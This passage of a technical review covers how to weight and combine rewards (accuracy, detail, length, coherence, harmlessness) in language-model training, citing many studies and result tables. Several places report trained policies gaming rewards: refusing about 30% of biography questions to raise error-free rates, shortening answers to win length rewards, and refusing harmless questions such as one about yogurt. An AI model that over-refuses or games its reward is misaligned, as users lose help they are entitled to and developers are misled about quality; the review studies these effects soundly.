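| Test | Answers with no errors | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a document) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact (broad factual questions) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
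| FActScore (biographies) | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On the first two tests, the policy became more accurate by leaving out correct information as well as errors. On biographies it made half as many claims, but more of them were correct, so fewer claims didn't mean less detail. However, the 44.2% error-free rate includes refusals, which the test counts as answers without errors. The trained policy refused about 30% of the biography questions, and only about a fifth of the answers it did give were free of errors.

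Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. The first reward compared the number of claims in the new answer with the number in the original model's answer. It lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests, probably in part because it counted false claims as well as true ones. The second gave a point when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original. It barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the new answers even when they were shorter, because the originals contained so many errors, although they had instructed it to ignore accuracy.

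Neither Meta's detail term nor these alternatives identify which facts an answer lacks. The same group returned to this problem in August 2026, when Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared a general detail reward with a rubric of key points for each question. They kept the all-or-nothing accuracy reward and held everything except the reward constant:

| Rewards | Qwen3-4B: no errors | Rubric coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: no errors | Rubric coverage | Claims |
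|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Accuracy | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Accuracy, detail, relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Accuracy, rubric, relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
| Rubric | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

With weights of 0.1 on both detail and relevance, Qwen wrote 70% more claims than with the accuracy reward alone, while DeepSeek wrote hardly any more. The effect of the same weights may therefore vary greatly between models. Qwen's answers also contained more claims than before training but covered less of the rubric, so some of the new claims were not what the questions called for.

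Adding the rubric raised coverage in both models. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the rubric reward, because the same procedure produced the training and test rubrics. Policies trained with the rubric reward still gave fewer error-free answers than those trained with the general detail reward, so coverage and accuracy continued to conflict.

### Sweeping several weights

Other experiments suggest that the exact weights sometimes matter less than whether a reward is present at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Baidu, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three factual rewards. The first measures how much of a checklist of verified facts the answer covers, and the second how often it gets those facts right when it addresses them. The third scores the truthfulness of every claim. The recall figure compares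 the number of supported facts with a target of 32:

| Weight on coverage | Weight on checklist accuracy | Weight on truthfulness | Recall, LongWiki | Supported share, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.68 | 42% | 95% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.70 | 49% | 96% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 55% | 95% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 68% | 49% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 72% | 37% |

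Across the first three rows, more weight on truthfulness made the answers more accurate with almost no loss of recall. Without the coverage reward, recall and the win rate fell sharply. A developer who tested only the first and last rows would see a steady trade-off between accuracy and detail, and would miss the third row, which improves accuracy while keeping almost all of the recall. But the three weights always add up to 1, so each row changes at least two of them, and the table doesn't show the separate effect of any one weight.

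Li and colleagues at Baidu also added a reward for the number of claims to a reward for accuracy, starting from a different model. Their win rate on LongFact rose from 29.6% to 70.3%, whereas Meta's win rate fell when it rewarded detail without relevance. One likely reason is that Baidu's judge ranked answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, while Meta's assessed how well they followed the request. Whether more detail looks like an improvement can therefore depend on the judge.

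Rewarding accuracy and coverage together can improve both. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of video descriptions, a reward for accuracy alone produced captions with a precision of 43.1%. Rewarding both accuracy and coverage raised precision to 48.2% and also improved recall.

### A procedure for setting weights

These experiments suggest the following order of work:

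1. Decide what to measure before training. For long answers, this means at least the supported share of claims, the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, relevance, completeness, length and refusals. Set a minimum for anything that must not get worse, and include some tasks outside the training set. Use a different judge from the one that supplies the reward.
2. Put the rewards on comparable scales, and check whether any of them depends on the number of sentences or claims. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions, describes scaling every reward to between 0 and 1 before searching for weights.
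3. Collect pairs of real answers that differ in detail and accuracy, and calculate the weight at which each pair ties. Ask people which answer they prefer. Each choice gives an upper or lower limit for the weight. If the limits contradict each other, different requests probably need different weights.
4. Train with all the rewards, then remove one at a time. Start every run from the same checkpoint, with the same data and amount of training.
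5. Fix one weight and vary another over at least three values. Fixing one matters because, with a KL penalty, doubling every weight has the same effect on the training objective as halving β. Try values close to zero as well, since the effect may reverse or suddenly grow there.
6. Repeat the most promising comparisons with a second weight changed, in case the two rewards interact, and with different random seeds. Choose among the settings on one set of questions, then confirm the choice on another.

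How much effort to spend searching for the best reward weights depends on how much the choice changes the scores. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a paper on a system for writing medical case reports, tested four sets of weights from the same checkpoint, and their average scores differed by only 1.03 points out of 100. Unless scores vary by less than that between repeated runs with the same weights, there is little reason to prefer one set to another.

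An average can also hide a change in one of the measures behind it, so the developer should compare those measures separately before concluding that the weights don't matter. If none of them changes, further tuning is unlikely to help. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes cases where changing a weight only delays when a secondary reward takes over.

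## Giving one preference priority when weights fail

A developer who cares more about correctness than brevity would normally give correctness the larger weight. This can fail when one reward is much easier to raise than the other. For example, a policy can shorten almost any answer by stopping sooner, but it has to reason better to get more answers right.

### The easy reward comes first

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, on competition mathematics. They used two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained on about 40,000 problems, with 16 answers to each.

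With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached the maximum length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully with GDPO, but in the GRPO run it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model several times, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. Before training, 85.6% of its answers to AIME problems exceeded the length limit. After GDPO training with equal weights, 0.2% did. The share was 1.5% with a length weight of 0.75 and 0.8% with a weight of 0.5. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, and the share was still only 3.9%. At every weight, the trained model was less accurate on AIME than the untrained one.

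Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the rewards. The arithmetic of GDPO suggests a further reason. Consider again the group of 16 answers in which eight are correct and only one, a correct answer, is too long. These are the advantages before the final normalisation across the batch:

| Answer | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0.5 | Length weight 0.25 | Length reward only if correct |
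|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the limit | +1.22 | +1.09 | +1.03 | +2.07 |
| Correct but too long | −2.78 | −0.91 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| Wrong but within the limit | −0.72 | −0.84 | −0.91 | −1.82 |

With a length weight of 0.5, the long correct answer still has a lower advantage than the short wrong ones. Its advantage becomes positive only when the weight is below about 0.26. Real groups vary, but this example fits the finding that moderate changes to the weight had little effect.

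In GRPO, the weight on the length reward can cancel out. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, the total rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these totals, so rewards of 0 and 0.25 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Reducing the weight therefore doesn't weaken the training toward brevity on questions the policy can't yet answer.

### Conditioned rewards

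A conditioned reward counts only if another requirement is met:

length reward = 1 if the answer is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise

More generally, the developer gives the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. A wrong answer then gets no reward for being short, so a group of wrong answers no longer pushes the policy towards brevity. The last column of the table above shows the effect when some answers are correct. The long correct answer gets a small positive advantage, and the short wrong answers get a much lower advantage than before.

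Liu and colleagues tested this reward on the 7-billion-parameter model with the same four weights. These are the AIME results with GDPO:

| Length weight | Accuracy, plain reward | Over the limit | Accuracy, conditioned reward | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
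| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With equal weights, conditioning turned a loss of accuracy into a gain, but about one answer in eight ran over the limit. Answers probably grew longer mostly on hard problems, where the policy rarely earned the length reward. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.6 percentage points is between one and two problems. Across all five test sets, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 4.9%.

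Liu and colleagues also report that weights behave more predictably after conditioning. This is true of GRPO, where lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of AIME answers over the limit from 29.2% to 51.2%, and accuracy from 53.3% to 56.8%. But with GDPO, the share jumped at the first reduction and then barely moved, and accuracy didn't improve, so a developer using it would have had little reason to lower the weight.

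In a second comparison, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, a study at the AI company Cohere, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness. GDPO with equal weights cut the average solution from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. With 25 times as much weight on correctness, accuracy was 70.0%, slightly below the starting point. When the model received the other two rewards only for correct answers, accuracy was 73.4%. That run also omitted GDPO's separate normalisation, so restricting the rewards to correct answers was not the only difference.

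The main drawback of a conditioned reward is that it gives nothing to answers that narrowly miss the condition. In their programming experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to code that passed every test, so a program that passed nine tests out of ten got no reward for brevity. That may be reasonable for code, but it would work badly for long factual answers. In the Peking University and Xiaomi experiments, only 5% of biographies were free of errors before training, so a length reward that required a perfect answer would almost never apply. The developer would have to choose a lower threshold, such as 90% of claims supported.

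### All requirements at once

If several requirements are equally essential, the developer can set the reward to the lowest of their scores. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), published in September by a laboratory at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses this rule for game characters that chat with players:

reward = min(format, length, diversity)

Each of the three scores is 0 or 1. The format score is 1 if the reply uses the correct markup for a character's actions. The length score is 1 if the text, not counting descriptions of actions, is between 1 and 100 characters long. The diversity score is 0 if any sentence is too similar to one the character has already used. If the scores were added, a well-formatted and original monologue of 300 characters would score 2 out of 3. Taking the minimum gives it 0, the same as a reply that fails all three criteria.

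The developers applied this reward after fine-tuning on example conversations. The scores below are out of 100:

| | 8B model, before | After | 4B model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.8 | 98.5 | 68.6 | 92.1 |
| Diversity | 85.2 | 94.9 | 85.2 | 93.4 |
| Consistency with the character | 86.2 | 86.0 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Consistency with earlier conversation | 82.4 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 67.5 |

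Length and diversity improved a lot, but consistency with the earlier conversation, which the reward doesn't cover, fell. The fall may be partly due to chance. In a second test with five runs per model, the consistency score fell for the larger model but rose for the smaller one, and it varied widely between runs. The report also doesn't compare using the minimum with using a sum, so it doesn't show whether the minimum caused the improvement.

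The reward becomes sparse when the policy rarely meets every requirement. If an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of three requirements, 12.5% of answers score 1, and about a third of groups of eight contain no such answer. If the chance is 20%, 94% of groups contain none. A group in which every score is 0 gives GRPO no training signal. KuaiRP avoided this problem because its fine-tuned model already met the requirements most of the time.

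### A floor under a secondary preference

A developer may want the most helpful answers possible as long as coherence stays above some level. This is a constrained problem:

maximise primary preference − β × KL, subject to secondary preference ≥ floor

The usual way to solve it is to add the secondary preference to the reward with a multiplier, λ, which changes during training:

reward = primary + λ × secondary

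new λ = max(0, λ + step × (floor − current average of secondary))

The multiplier rises while the average is below the floor and falls while the average is above it, eventually reaching zero if possible. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a general version in which some preferences have fixed weights and others have floors with multipliers.

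In the earlier example with a long, incoherent answer, equal weights on length and coherence reduced mean coherence to 0.47. Suppose the developer instead sets a floor of 0.9 for mean coherence, and training adjusts the weight on coherence, called the multiplier, to meet it. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.43, and it settles at about 2.16. If the weight on length were 0.5, the multiplier would settle at 1.30.

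This approach entered language-model training in 2023, mainly to set upper limits. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models, each a good guide to quality only up to a certain score, and used multipliers to keep each score within its useful range. Safe RLHF, from the same year, maximised helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). This limit on harm is equivalent to a minimum level of harmlessness.

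Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply floors to comparison data directly, without a reward model. Their method, MOPO, maximises the chance that an answer wins on the primary preference, subject to a minimum chance of winning on each secondary one. They trained Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on three preferences and scored the results with separate reward models:

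| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO (DPO with a weighted sum) | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM (weights supplied with each request) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO achieved about half the helpfulness of training on helpfulness alone, but it kept the other two scores positive. PARM did better on harmlessness. Agnihotri and colleagues also set lower and upper limits on answer length, and the average length stayed within them while helpfulness improved.

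*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) measures more directly whether training meets a floor. The policy chose between two candidate answers and had to maximise safety while keeping average helpfulness at −0.647 or higher. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just below the floor, and safety also improved. On unfamiliar examples, helpfulness was −0.629, which is above the floor. These scores come from learned reward models, so they don't show whether people would find the answers helpful enough.

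The developer still has to choose the floor, which can take as much work as choosing a weight. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports setting a limit for the 2023 method by training several policies without a KL penalty, comparing each one's rewards with a gold model's scores, and taking the most cautious result. It also reports that the original way of bounding the multiplier left it too high for too long after the policy had met the limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF because it adjusts the policy and the multiplier at the same time.

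MOPO avoids the search for floors by regularly resetting each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved, but this weakens the guarantee. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy always settles exactly at the floor, five resets could lower that floor to 59% of its original level. A developer with a firm minimum should keep the floor fixed.

### A strict order of importance

In a strict, or lexicographic, order, a lower-ranked preference matters only when two answers are equal on every higher-ranked one. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If accuracy ranks above brevity, a wrong answer can't beat a correct one by being shorter.

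Jang and colleagues apply this idea to distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. They first train a specialist model for each preference or closely related group of preferences. The student then writes answers, and a program checks each answer against the rewards in order of importance. The first reward it fails determines the teacher:

teacher = specialist for the first reward that is below its maximum (for yes-or-no rewards) or below the group's average (for graded rewards)

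When correctness has top priority, a wrong answer always goes to the specialist teacher for correctness, whatever the answer's length. If an answer passes every check, the student trains towards its own existing probabilities, which leaves it almost unchanged. A second step removes any part of the chosen specialist's correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist at the same token.

The researchers measure several qualities that other studies combine. A judge model rates a solution's clarity (whether it states the main idea early and then follows it), its efficiency (whether it avoids repetition and dead ends), its verification of the answer and the validity of its steps. The average of these ratings is the reasoning quality. Conciseness depends only on the number of tokens, L:

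conciseness = 1 − 0.5 × L / (16,384 + L)

In the main experiment, the order was correctness, reasoning quality, conciseness. One specialist covered the first two rewards and another covered the third. These are averages over three mathematics competitions, with 50 answers per problem:

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
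| Conditioned rewards | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Strict order | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| Specialist in correctness and reasoning | 74.4% | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Specialist in conciseness | 71.1% | 0.708 | 0.813 |

The student matched the first specialist on the two most important rewards but was only slightly more concise, so it had gained little from the second specialist. Three training runs gave accuracies between 74.1% and 75.1%, all above that of the model trained with conditioned rewards, but Jang and colleagues trained that model only once. Strict ordering also requires more training, because the developer has to train every specialist first.

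Strict ordering can leave the lower-ranked preferences with very little training. If answers pass each of four checks 70% of the time, only 24% reach the fifth. Jang and colleagues tested a longer order with five rewards and four specialists. Accuracy rose to 74.8%, but verification and efficiency, ranked third and fourth, ended slightly below where they started. Conciseness, ranked fifth, still improved. They suggest guaranteeing each specialist a minimum share of the answers.

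The results provide little evidence about whether a strict order can protect coherence. Clarity is the rating closest to coherence, but training a specialist in clarity barely improved that rating, so the researchers left the specialist out. In the main experiment, clarity made up a quarter of the reasoning score, and in the longer order it was not ranked separately.

### One choice under different rules

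The rules can favour different answers to the same question. Suppose accuracy matters more than detail, and the policy could give any of these answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.3 | 1.30 |
| Moderate | 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| Expansive | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.70 |

The equally weighted sum gives the highest score to the expansive answer. Requiring an accuracy of at least 0.9 rules that answer out, and the moderate answer then wins because it has more detail than the cautious one. If the answers are instead ranked by accuracy first, with the other preferences used only to break ties, the cautious answer wins.

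The moderate answer is on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum of detail and accuracy ranks it first. If detail has a weight of 1, the moderate answer beats the expansive one only when accuracy has a weight above 3.3, and beats the cautious one only when that weight is below 2.

A multiplier has the same limitation, because at any moment it is just a weight. Constrained methods usually apply the floor to the average, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises. A policy that gives the cautious answer half the time and the expansive one half the time has an average accuracy of 0.90, which meets the floor, and an average detail of 0.6. That is more than the moderate answer's 0.4, but half the readers get an answer in which a fifth of the content is wrong.

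A conditioned reward applies the floor to each answer. If detail counts only when accuracy is at least 0.9, the three answers score 1.30, 1.35 and 0.80, and the moderate one wins. The result depends heavily on the threshold, however, and raising it to 0.96 makes the cautious answer win. With the threshold at 0.9, if a checking error lowered the moderate answer's measured accuracy to 0.89, its score would fall from 1.35 to 0.89.

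Requiring both accuracy of 0.9 and detail of 0.5 would give all three answers a score of 0, so the policy would learn nothing from this group. A fully strict order would rank the cautious answer above the moderate one even if the moderate one had accuracy of 0.999 and every relevant detail. The rule that Jang and colleagues use is less strict with graded rewards. The group's average accuracy is about 0.92, so both the cautious and the moderate answer pass the first check. Both fall below the group's average for detail, so the specialist in detail becomes their teacher.

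## Training one model to offer several balances

Fixed weights give every user the same balance. In the earlier table, version P of a policy gives three correct facts in 30 words, Q gives six in 70, and R gives nine in 130. Each suits some readers, but a developer who chooses Q gives too much detail to someone in a hurry and too little to someone studying the subject. Alternatively, the developer can let each user set the balance after training.

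The most direct way is to train a separate model for each weight setting. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made this cheaper with MODPO, an extension of DPO. It needs preference pairs for one quality and a reward model for the other. If the pairs have weight w and the reward model's score s has weight 1 − w, the loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ((β × (R(chosen) − R(rejected)) − (1 − w) × (s(chosen) − s(rejected))) / w)

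where R is again DPO's log-ratio. Suppose the pairs express a preference for detail and s measures brevity. The judges' choices imply a one-point lead for the more detailed answer, which is two points worse on brevity. The loss trains the policy to give that answer a lead of w × 1 − (1 − w) × 2. This is +0.4 when w is 0.8 and −0.5 when w is 0.5, so at equal weights the policy learns to favour the answer the judges rejected. The length-regularised DPO loss works the same way, with a count of tokens in place of the reward model.

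On a safety task, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. On long answers to factual questions, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with reinforcement learning. MODPO's results were at least comparable to those of reinforcement learning. But eleven weight settings still require eleven models, which the developer has to train, store and switch between.

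### Measuring a set of balances

To judge an adjustable model, researchers run it at several weight settings and plot the average scores. They usually summarise the plot by its hypervolume, which for two preferences is the area of the region that the points dominate, measured from a reference point that is worse than all of them. For P, Q and R, the reference point could be an answer with no facts and 150 words:

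| Version | Correct facts | Words saved, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 120 |
| Q | 6 | 80 |
| R | 9 | 20 |

Each point dominates a rectangle, and the rectangles overlap. Counting the overlaps once gives three strips:

- from 0 to 20 words saved, R sets the height: 20 × 9 = 180
- from 20 to 80, Q does: 60 × 6 = 360
- from 80 to 120, P does: 40 × 3 = 120

The hypervolume is 660. Adding the wasteful version S, with six facts in 110 words, changes nothing, because its rectangle lies inside Q's.

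A second model that gives seven facts in 50 words at every setting has a hypervolume of 100 × 7, or 700. This is higher than the first model's, even though changing the second model's setting has no effect. With a reference point of 200 words, the first model's hypervolume is higher, at 1,110 to 1,050. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only when the reference point and the reward scales are the same.

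Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which setting produced which point, so a control that worked backwards would score as high as one that worked correctly. Kendall's tau measures the order of the results separately. It is the number of pairs of settings whose results come out in the intended order, minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so a perfect control scores 1.

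### Averaging parameters

Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, trains only one model per preference, all from the same checkpoint. When a user asks for 70% detail and 30% brevity, the developer multiplies every parameter of the detail model by 0.7 and the matching parameter of the brevity model by 0.3, then adds the two products. This produces a single model of the usual size without further training.

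This average can miss the best balance. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show why with a model that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

reward 1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

reward 2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these two solutions gives (2, 0), where the mean reward is −3.5. The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), where the mean reward is −2.6. The two points differ because the second reward falls four times as steeply as the first when y moves away from each reward's optimum, and a model trained on only one reward has no information about how steeply the other falls.

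Bone Soups therefore trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one model learns from 40% of the first reward and 60% of the second, and the other from the reverse. Averaging their solutions gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right.

The merging coefficients then have to account for the mixtures each model was trained on. If the two models were trained on 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures and a user wants 60/40, the first model gets a coefficient of 0.75 and the second 0.25, since 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60. A 90/10 balance requires coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, which put the merged model outside the range between the two trained ones.

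Xie and colleagues tested this with the relevance, factuality and completeness rewards from Fine-Grained RLHF, in one of the few tests on the qualities of long answers. The method achieved a higher hypervolume than rewarded soups on all three pairs of rewards: 0.35 against 0.28 for factuality and relevance, 0.86 against 0.82 for completeness and relevance, and 0.20 against 0.17 for factuality and completeness. The gains depend on the training mixture. When another group later repeated the method on a chat task, the range of balances collapsed with a 60/40 mixture.

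*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) tests length most directly, but on a smaller scale. Erdogan trained one update for helpfulness and another for verbosity on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using 6,000 preference pairs for each. He trained a straight-line approximation of the network around its starting parameters, so that doubling an update doubles its effect and the effects of different updates add up, which isn't true of an ordinary network. When he fixed the helpfulness update and raised the verbosity update to as much as five times its trained size, this version's scores changed smoothly. Ordinary parameter mixing reached very low verbosity at some settings, but helpfulness fell sharply. A reward model assigned the scores, based on responses to only 100 requests.

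### Weights as an input

A single policy can also learn to take the weights as part of its prompt. In an early example, *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to balance helpfulness and verbosity. For each request, they put a random pair of weights in the prompt, sampled several answers, and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest weighted score. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity favor a helpful but short answer. With these weights, an answer that scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity gets 22 points, while a shorter one that scores 65 and 30 gets 34.

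The prompt contains weights rather than target scores because a user who states target scores can request a combination that no response can achieve. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with top helpfulness and minimal verbosity. Such a summary may not exist, and the model's response to the request is then unpredictable. Weights set only the relative importance of each quality, so every setting has a best achievable answer.

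Multi-Objective Control, or MOC, applies reinforcement learning to the same idea. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, published in April, trained Llama-2-7B as follows:

1. Draw a request and one of eleven weight settings, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 in steps of 0.1.
2. Put the two weights in front of the request and have the policy answer.
3. Score the answer with a separate reward model for each preference.
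4. Update the policy with PPO towards two goals. One is a high weighted sum. The other is a pair of average scores, suitably rescaled, that lies close to the pair of weights.
5. Recalculate the balance between the two goals at each step, so that the update serves both where it can.

The second goal makes the policy follow the weights, but it can also hold scores down. After the rescaling, an average answer scores 1. Equal weights of 0.5, taken literally as targets, would put both scores one standard deviation below the running average, while the first goal pushes them up.

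The preferences were humour, harmlessness and helpfulness. RiC, one of the methods compared, fine-tunes a model on answers marked with their reward scores:

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| RiC | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Separate model per setting | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The separate models were at a disadvantage because they covered only five weight settings. MOC's Kendall's tau was 1.00 for both pairs, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for RiC, but rewarded soups nearly matched MOC with 1.00 and 0.96.

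MOC also followed weights not used in training, with a tau of 1.00 on four random sets, all of which lay between those used in training. On humour and helpfulness, its hypervolume in this test was only 2% to 21% above RiC's, whereas in the main comparison it was more than double RiC's. The two tests used different weight settings, so the size of MOC's advantage depends on how one measures it.

Unlike MOC, some methods use several rewards to find one good compromise. For example, *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) trained models on positive sentiment and response length together, but produced a single balance that users could not adjust.

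### Choosing which weights to practise

A policy that takes preference weights as input has to be trained on different weight settings. These are usually drawn at random, which can leave some users poorly served. Suppose 10% of the settings are hard to satisfy. A change that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard 10% raises the average by 0.8 points, so training favours it.

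No single distribution for sampling preference weights during training works well in every case. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, showed that training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it left the model able to offer hardly any range of balances, and training on weights that strongly favoured one preference restored that range.

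Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the draw during training. It starts by drawing all settings equally often, and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw eight settings, have the policy answer a request under each, and calculate the weighted scores.
2. Shift the draw towards the kinds of settings that scored low. This step compares each reward with others in the batch, so a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate.
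3. Draw settings for 64 new requests and update the policy with PPO on the weighted rewards.

The method always samples a range of settings, because if it trained only on the worst one, it would jump to a different one as soon as that setting improved. A weakness is that some settings may score low however much the policy is trained on them, and the method would keep returning to them.

Lee and colleagues also used Llama-2-7B, and trained it on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful requests. The hypervolumes and lowest scores below are averages of five runs. "Lowest" is the weighted score at the setting a method served worst, and Panacea is another single-model method, with a fixed draw:

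| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Lowest | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Lowest | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 0.76 | 8.9 | 1.08 | 9 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 0.67 | at least 19 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.8 | 0.29 | 5.5 | 0.35 | 19 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 0.20 | 20 |
| RiC | 6.6 | 0.02 | 4.5 | −0.05 | 20 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven settings took 102 GPU hours. The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness only.

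MAESTRO's scores can't be compared with MOC's, because the two studies used different requests and reference points, and neither tested the other's method. Their results for older methods also conflict, since RiC beat rewarded soups on both pairs in the MOC study but lost on both in the MAESTRO study.

Neither study tested length against coherence. The closest pair is humour and helpfulness in the MAESTRO study, whose prompt describes humour as brief and casual and helpfulness as thorough and rich in facts. But a humour classifier supplied the reward, and answers were limited to 128 tokens. On a third pair, summary quality and faithfulness to the original post, MAESTRO nearly tied with Bone Soups, 1.48 to 1.47.

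Lee and colleagues attribute the tie to a lack of conflict between the two summary rewards. On the untrained policy's answers, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models agreed only 26% of the time about which of two answers was better, so improving one score usually lowered the other. The two summary rewards agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected of unrelated scores. One answer can therefore do well on both, which leaves a user little to adjust. A developer can measure this agreement before building a control. The results may justify a control for detail and brevity. Coherence probably suits a minimum score better, since hardly anyone wants a less coherent answer.

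### What the control leaves unsolved

The control adjusts answers according to the reward scores used in training, which may not measure what its label describes. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when the weights favoured harmlessness. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a reward model not used in training penalised them. A control for brevity could fail in a similar way. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method that stops a model early and cuts the number of tokens by 47.6% without leaving answers visibly unfinished, but warns that an answer can be complete in structure and still lack information the user asked for. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) addresses weak control by training a model so that its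 answers under different weights are easier to tell apart, though the differences still have to be ones that users want.

Users may also not know which weights they want. Suppose a slider sets the penalty per word anywhere from 0 to 0.2 facts, and the model gives whichever of P, Q and R then scores best. It gives R below 0.05, Q between 0.05 and 0.075, and P above that. The middle balance takes up only an eighth of the slider, and moving the slider within the range above 0.075, which is more than half of it, doesn't change the answer. He and colleagues suggest translating ordinary instructions into weights. For a current model, "answer in two sentences" may be enough on its own. Lee and colleagues found that their trained policy covered four to five times the range that the same prompts produced in the untrained model, but they used an old model, and newer ones probably follow such instructions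 better.

Finally, a model can respond perfectly to its control and still give worse answers than it should. If P, Q and R each lost one fact, the control would still have a Kendall's tau of 1, but all three would lie inside the Pareto front. Training separate models for a few settings gives a useful comparison, but it doesn't establish the best possible front. In two of Xie and colleagues' three comparisons on long answers, the merged models did better than the separately trained ones, so the separate models had room to improve.

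## Checking what the trained model gave up

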